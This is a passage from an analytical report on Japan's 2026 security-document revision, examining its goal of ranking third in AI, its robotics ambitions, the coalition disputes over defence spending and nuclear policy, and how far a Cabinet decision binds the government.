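| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom, $5.9 billion |
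| AI patents granted, 2024 | 15,900 | 98,000 | South Korea, about 7,400 |
| Robots installed, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | Japan, 44,500 |
| Stanford's combined score, 2025 edition | 78.6 | 37.0 | India, 21.6 |

Japan would need about $4.8 billion more in private AI investment a year to match the United Kingdom, and about $285 billion more to match the United States. A country could therefore rank third and still have too little money to compete with American developers on the largest models.

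China's private investment figure is close to the United Kingdom's, but it excludes state investment funds. Researchers estimate that these funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2000 to 2023.

### Can Japan lead where AI meets machines?

The Secretariat thinks Japan can use its high-quality industrial data to make itself indispensable in physical AI. The robot figures partly support this. Few countries have as many robots to collect data from, or as many factories where new robots can be tested.

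But the figures show how many robots a country has, not how many use AI. A robot that repeats the same programmed weld counts the same as one that can pick up unfamiliar objects.

China is pursuing the same opportunity with far more robots. In its five-year plan for 2026–2030, the government puts robotics at the centre of industry and wants to shift AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

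American companies are also well funded. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds general-purpose AI models for robots, raised $600 million, more than half of what all Japanese AI companies raised from private investors that year.

Japan therefore has a good case for being among the top three countries in the use of robots, but a top-three place in the AI that controls them is still mostly a hope.

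### Would Japan remain a customer without a frontier model?

The more pessimistic view is that a country without its own frontier model will always have to buy or borrow one. The LDP's call for technological independence in AI, described in News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*, stems from this worry.

The way companies release models supports it. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. They kept the training code private for 80 of the 95, so outsiders could not easily reproduce those models. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models showed that foreign customers can lose access to models they use through an API.

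However, a useful model need not be enormous. xAI's Grok 4 has almost 90 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model. Olmo still achieved similar results on several tests in 2025, partly because its developers chose their training data carefully. Japan could build models of Olmo's size much more cheaply than enormous ones, although they would not match the best new models at everything.

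Countries also depend on foreign suppliers to different degrees. Even the United States, which leads in models, relies on TSMC to make almost all of its advanced AI chips. A buyer is much safer if its suppliers need something in return, and Japan already has some of that protection because it supplies chip materials.

*AI as Statecraft*, an article by Mark Esposito and Bruno Sergi carried by the Japan Herald in June 2026, argues that chip numbers, investment and patents are only proxies for AI power, and that the real contest is to get organisations to adopt the technology. Esposito and Sergi think a customer that uses AI well could gain more than a producer that does not. This is encouraging for a country without a frontier model, but Japan's record on adoption is not yet strong enough for it to benefit.

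Both judgements about Japan could be true. Its companies might make many of the world's best robots and still rent the AI inside them from an American or Chinese developer. The government's robot foundation model is meant to prevent that, so its results in 2027 and 2029 will be better evidence than today's rankings.

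## Who decides the final text, and how binding would the goal be?

The Cabinet and the National Security Council will decide the final text of the three documents without a vote in the Diet. Before they decide, the ruling parties negotiate over the drafts and the expert panel gives advice.

The government was aiming for a decision on 18 December 2026. In early December the parties were still arguing about nuclear weapons, submarines and money, but no dispute over the AI goal had become public.

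### From draft to decision

The Secretariat drafts the National Security Strategy, and the Ministry of Defense prepares the plans for the armed forces. The expert panel advises the government but cannot block anything. Its chair is Kenichiro Sasae, a former ambassador to the United States.

CCTV News reported that the panel was due to submit its report in the week of 7 December. That left less than two weeks before the planned decision, and the government had already shown the LDP outlines of the documents in November. The report could still affect a few disputed sentences, but the panel had a better chance to shape the overall plan at its earlier meetings.

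Negotiations between the parties matter more at this stage. In 2022 the LDP had to win over Komeito, then its partner, and the two disagreed mainly over counterstrike capability, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026). The LDP's new partner, Ishin, wants to go further than the LDP on several points, so the coalition talks now push the documents further instead of restraining them.

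| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | The expert panel first meets |
| 9 June | The LDP's General Council approves the party's proposals |
| 17 June | Ishin issues its proposals |
| 4 August | The Secretariat presents the AI goal to the panel |
| 10 November | LDP and Ishin negotiators meet |
| 11 November | Two LDP defence bodies begin discussing the revision |
| 25 November | An LDP meeting broadly approves the economic security outline |
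| 1 December | LDP and Ishin negotiators discuss the defence total |
| Week of 7 December | The panel is due to report |
| 18 December | Planned decision |

### What the two parties proposed on AI

Both parties treated AI mainly as a military technology in their June proposals. In *自民党の安保提言* (2026), Keio University professor Ken Jimbo told Nikkei that the LDP's most important point was a change in how Japan would fight, built around AI, unmanned equipment and networks. The party wanted drones that were expendable in large numbers and better systems for monitoring the battlefield.

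Two former officers interviewed by Nikkei were more cautious about using AI to replace people. Ryoichi Oriki, who once led the Self-Defense Forces' Joint Staff, supported AI for intelligence and command but said there was no simple formula for how many people a given number of drones could replace. Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel, thought Japan should instead focus on making military service a well-paid and respected career.

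In *「危機の30年」時代の国家安全保障戦略* (2026), the Ishin party called for the large-scale use of AI and unmanned equipment. It argued that the American attack on Iran in 2026 had shown that "algorithmic warfare" had arrived, in which AI links sensors, networks and precision weapons to attack a country's "nervous system" rather than its "body".

Ishin also built its proposals around autonomy and indispensability. It used "indispensability" to mean becoming an ally the United States could not do without, whereas the government hopes to make Japanese technology hard for any country to replace. Ishin put its chapter on AI in the defence part of its proposals. The main text on energy and economic security fits on one page of a document more than 120 pages long.

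Ishin's summary sets no target for Japan's rank in AI, and none of the experts in the Nikkei interviews mentioned one in the LDP's proposals. The LDP had covered AI as an industry in a separate white paper in May, which is much closer to the economic security draft.

One of Ishin's funding ideas could still help the AI goal. The party wants new money for the whole National Security Strategy, the top of the three documents, which covers diplomacy, intelligence, defence and the economy. In 2022 the government added up the costs of the Defense Buildup Program and then looked for money to pay for it. If the government funded the strategy too, economic aims such as the AI goal would have a stronger claim on the budget.

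### The disputes in early December

On 17 November, Newtalk relayed a Kyodo report that the government planned an exception to the third non-nuclear principle, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. According to CCTV News, the exception would apply in an emergency.

Ishin wants to review the ban and begin studying nuclear sharing, in which an ally helps plan for or deliver American nuclear weapons. Takaichi said the wording of the principles was open to discussion. But China News Service, citing Japanese media, reported in *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026) that several people at an LDP meeting on 1 December were wary of an exception. The expert panel was expected to favour keeping all three principles while noting that some people wanted to discuss the third.

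In June the LDP called for an early study of submarines that could fire long-range missiles, possibly with "next-generation" propulsion. Ishin considers nuclear power the only workable choice and wants nuclear-powered submarines as soon as possible. At the 1 December meeting, some LDP members wanted to commit to nuclear-powered submarines, some wanted the documents to promise only a study, and others opposed the submarines.

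In mid-November the government was considering total defence spending of about 60 trillion yen for fiscal 2027 to 2031. The Ministry of Defense wanted 70 to 80 trillion and the Finance Ministry wanted less than 60 trillion, according to Jiji's *Japan Eyes 60 T. Yen in Defense Spending over Next 5 Years* (2026). Later that month the Asahi newspaper reported a figure of 56.3 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Japan eyeing $451b five-year defence plan, below military's wishes, Asahi reports* (2026).

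On 1 December, LDP and Ishin negotiators agreed that a total of nearly 60 trillion yen was too low. Some called for 70 trillion to more than 80 trillion yen, according to News On Japan's *Japan Eyes Massive Expansion of Five-Year Defense Spending*.

One LDP lawmaker called 60 trillion yen an "actual reduction", even though the current program is worth 43 trillion. The reason is that Japan will owe 16.8 trillion yen in instalments on equipment it has already ordered, as Jiji explained in *Japan Ruling Bloc Demands Defense Spending of 70 T. Yen or More* (2026). That would leave about 43 trillion, roughly the same as the current program.

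The current program also had to cover some older instalments, so the comparison makes the new plan look slightly worse than it is. But equipment cost 50–70% more than three years earlier, and the price of a patrol ship had risen from 8.9 billion yen to 14.3 billion, according to 日本時事新聞. The lawmaker was probably right that 60 trillion yen would buy less new equipment than the current program was meant to.

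By 5 December the government was considering a five-year defense budget of up to 70 trillion yen, Jiji reported in *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026). Takaichi was expected to decide soon. Taro Honda, who heads the LDP's National Defense Division, wanted an agreement by 11 December, before Takaichi left for a G20 summit in the United States, according to *LDP Official Sees Next Week as Crucial for Defense Spending Talks* (2026).

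Some proposals for reaching a higher total would count spending on economic security and the coast guard. This could give AI projects a place in a five-year spending plan for the first time. The government could also raise the total by moving existing projects under a new heading, without spending more.

### Was the AI goal disputed?

There is no sign that the AI goal was disputed. The LDP meeting on 25 November broadly approved the outline containing it, and accounts of the 1 December talks mention submarines, nuclear weapons and money, but not AI.

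This evidence is only moderately strong, because the parties negotiate in private. Four days after the first round of coalition talks, Ishin's website still had nothing about them, according to 日本時事新聞. A disagreement over one phrase about AI could easily have gone unreported.

The goal is also easy to accept because it has no budget of its own, and a politician who opposed it would have to argue that Japan should aim lower. The disputed items, by contrast, would commit Japan to large costs or change long-standing policy on nuclear weapons.

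### The expert panel's ties to industry and the media

The panel has 15 members, including former senior officials, academics and company leaders. Mariko Tsuji of the Japanese investigative newsroom Tansa argues in *「自衛隊と民間の一体化が必要」* (2026) that the panel gives official approval to a government plan for national mobilisation, and that some of its members have an interest in the outcome.

Of the panel's members, Takayuki Morita has the clearest stake in AI. He is president of NEC, which develops its own AI models and builds information systems, so it could profit from higher defence spending. Another member, Toshikazu Yamaguchi, is president of the Yomiuri newspaper, which often reports the government's security plans before its rivals do. Tansa also lists a senior figure from MUFG Bank. Former officials on the panel include Koji Yamazaki, who led the Joint Staff, and Tetsuro Kuroe, once the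 top civil servant at the Ministry of Defense.

A panel on technology and industry needs people who understand both, so including an executive is not improper by itself. The larger problem is that the government publishes only summaries of the discussion, without speakers' names. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether the August advice to favour Japanese AI models in sensitive fields came from Morita, whose company might sell such models, or from an academic with nothing to gain.

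Some papers that members submit carry their names, including those by Noriko Endo and Kazuto Suzuki. Publishing speakers' names as well would answer much of Tansa's criticism without removing anyone from the panel.

### Objections over cost and debt

The Japanese Communist Party's main objection is the burden on households. The June editorial in its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, noted that the LDP had cited the NATO countries' target of spending 3.5% of GDP on core military needs. The same share in Japan would be 23.6 trillion yen a year, compared with 10.6 trillion for defence and related spending in the initial fiscal 2026 budget. The party blames pressure from the Trump administration, which wants allies to spend 3.5% on defence and another 1.5% on related security.

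The figures under discussion in December were much lower. Seventy trillion yen over five years averages 14 trillion a year, or about 2.1% of the GDP implied by the newspaper's calculation. Related spending by other ministries could raise this somewhat. The LDP did not set a specific figure in June either, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike*. The newspaper was therefore using its 23.6 trillion figure to warn where American demands might lead, not to estimate spending under the present plan.

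Its concern about taxes is more immediate. Japan has already raised corporate and tobacco taxes to help pay for the 2022 program, and an income tax increase follows in January 2027. Takaichi was reportedly reluctant to raise taxes again, while Honda named both tax increases and government bonds as options. The government might publish only a broad funding plan in December, based on spending cuts elsewhere and non-tax revenue, and so decide how much to spend before fully explaining who would pay.

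The Finance Ministry is worried about the cost of government debt. On 27 October it told the expert panel that outstanding government bonds had passed 1,000 trillion yen and that the ten-year bond rate was above 3%, the highest in about 30 years. It expected interest payments to rise from 13.0 trillion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget to 16.6 trillion in fiscal 2027. That one-year increase almost equals the planned rise in annual spending under the Defense Buildup Program between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2027.

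The ministry presented this as a security problem. A country at war has to borrow heavily. By fiscal 2024, military spending had risen to 2.8 times its fiscal 2021 level in Russia and 13.9 times in Ukraine. If Japan borrows too much in peacetime, lenders may charge it higher interest or refuse to lend during a war. This argument fits the new definition of economic security well because it treats sound public finances as part of Japan's ability to keep fighting.

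Supporters of higher spending reply that too much caution also carries risks. Honda said it was unacceptable to put lives at risk by being stingy. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi warned that a shortage of money must not weaken disaster relief or surveillance around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama took a middle position, saying that Japan should base total spending on its defence needs rather than on a figure chosen in advance.

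### China's charge of remilitarisation

Chinese state media argue that the revision would end Japan's post-war restraint. China Military's *Hasty revision of "Three Security Documents" exposes Japan's impetuous drive* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese armed forces' news site, accuses Japan's right wing of pursuing "remilitarization". It points to the LDP's plans for more long-range missiles and for submarines that can launch them. Another article on the site, *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026), quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that Japan wants to "chip away" at legal limits on its military.

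Japan's government replies that its policy remains exclusively defensive and that it is responding to military growth nearby. Its Ministry of Defense calculated that China's annual defence budget had risen by about 15.4 trillion yen since fiscal 2022, compared with 3.6 trillion for Japan. The Chinese commentary describes China's activities as "normal" and does not discuss these figures.

The Chinese criticism is strongest on the policies Japan is changing, especially those on long-range strikes and nuclear weapons, and weaker as a description of Japan's intentions. Both articles appeared in June, before the Secretariat presented the AI goal, so they don't show whether China objects to that part of the draft.

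### What a Cabinet decision binds

A Cabinet decision binds ministers and their ministries, so officials have to plan their work and request money in line with it. It does not create legal duties for companies, local governments or private citizens, and a court could not order the government to reach third place in AI.

A later Cabinet can replace the documents, just as this one is replacing the 2022 versions. The non-nuclear principles show how little protection the text gives. In the 2022 strategy, the government said its policy of keeping them would not change, but within four years it was considering an exception. The lower house of the Diet had endorsed the principles in 1971, but that resolution was not a law either.

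The Diet controls most of what the government would need to pursue the AI goal:

- **Money:** The Diet must approve each year's budget, so the five-year defence total is a plan rather than guaranteed funding.
- **Taxes:** Any increase needs a law.
- **AI rules:** The planned penalties for providers of advanced AI need an amendment to the AI Promotion Act.
- **Defence industry:** The public body that would own weapons plants and might invest in start-ups needs a new law.

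The goal could still be useful inside the government. The economy ministry could cite it when asking the Finance Ministry for more computing power, for example, and the Secretariat could use it to press other ministries to cooperate. But officials could justify almost any AI project by saying it would help Japan catch up. Without a measure or a deadline, the goal does little to help them choose between projects.

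### How the 2022 targets fared

The 2022 documents contained both exact targets and much looser aims, which gives some idea of what may happen to the AI goal.

| Aim in 2022 | How exact it was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and related spending of 2% of 2022 GDP by fiscal 2027 | A figure and a date | Met in fiscal 2025 |
| 43.5 trillion yen of new defence contracts in five years | A figure and a date | Budgets covered 81% after four years |
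| New long-range missiles | Named weapons and dates | The upgraded Type-12 and the Tomahawk were a year ahead of schedule |
| Active cyber defence | A named policy without a date | The Diet passed the laws in May 2025, and they take full effect by 2027 |
| Security clearances for economic information | A promise to consider the idea | The Diet passed a law in May 2024, and it took effect a year later |
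| Cyber defences at least as good as those of leading Western countries | A comparison without a measure | No agreed way to judge |
| Enough people for the Self-Defense Forces | A broad aim | The share of lowest-rank posts filled fell from 75.6% to 60.7% in two years |

Japan has done well on its exact targets, but some were easier to meet than they look. The 2% target was based on GDP in 2022, so the 11 trillion yen that met it is only about 1.6% of the current GDP figure implied by Shimbun Akahata's calculation. The contracts target is also a sum of money, so Japan could meet it and still receive fewer ships and aircraft than it planned because prices have risen.

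Looser aims had mixed results. Under active cyber defence, the government watches communications data for signs of an attack and can break into an attacker's computers to stop it. The 2022 strategy set no date for these powers, but it described them clearly enough for officials to write a bill. The government at first said only that it would consider security clearances, which are background checks on people who handle secret information, but they became law before active cyber defence did.

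Recruitment went badly even though the government raised pay and improved conditions. The reserves were also short of people, with only about 70% of ordinary posts filled and less than half of the posts for reservists who train more often and can join front-line units. A law or a larger budget cannot by itself ensure that enough people enlist.

The closest match to the AI goal is Japan's promise to equal or surpass leading Western countries in cyber defence, which also compared Japan with others. Japan now has stronger cyber laws, but nobody can say officially whether it has caught up, because the government never chose a way to measure success.

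Precision therefore helped less than a specific next step the government could control, such as a purchase or a bill. Parts of the AI plan have such a step, including the robot model with its 2027 and 2029 targets. Third place depends on private investors, skilled workers and rival countries, and in that respect it is more like recruitment than like the 2% spending target.
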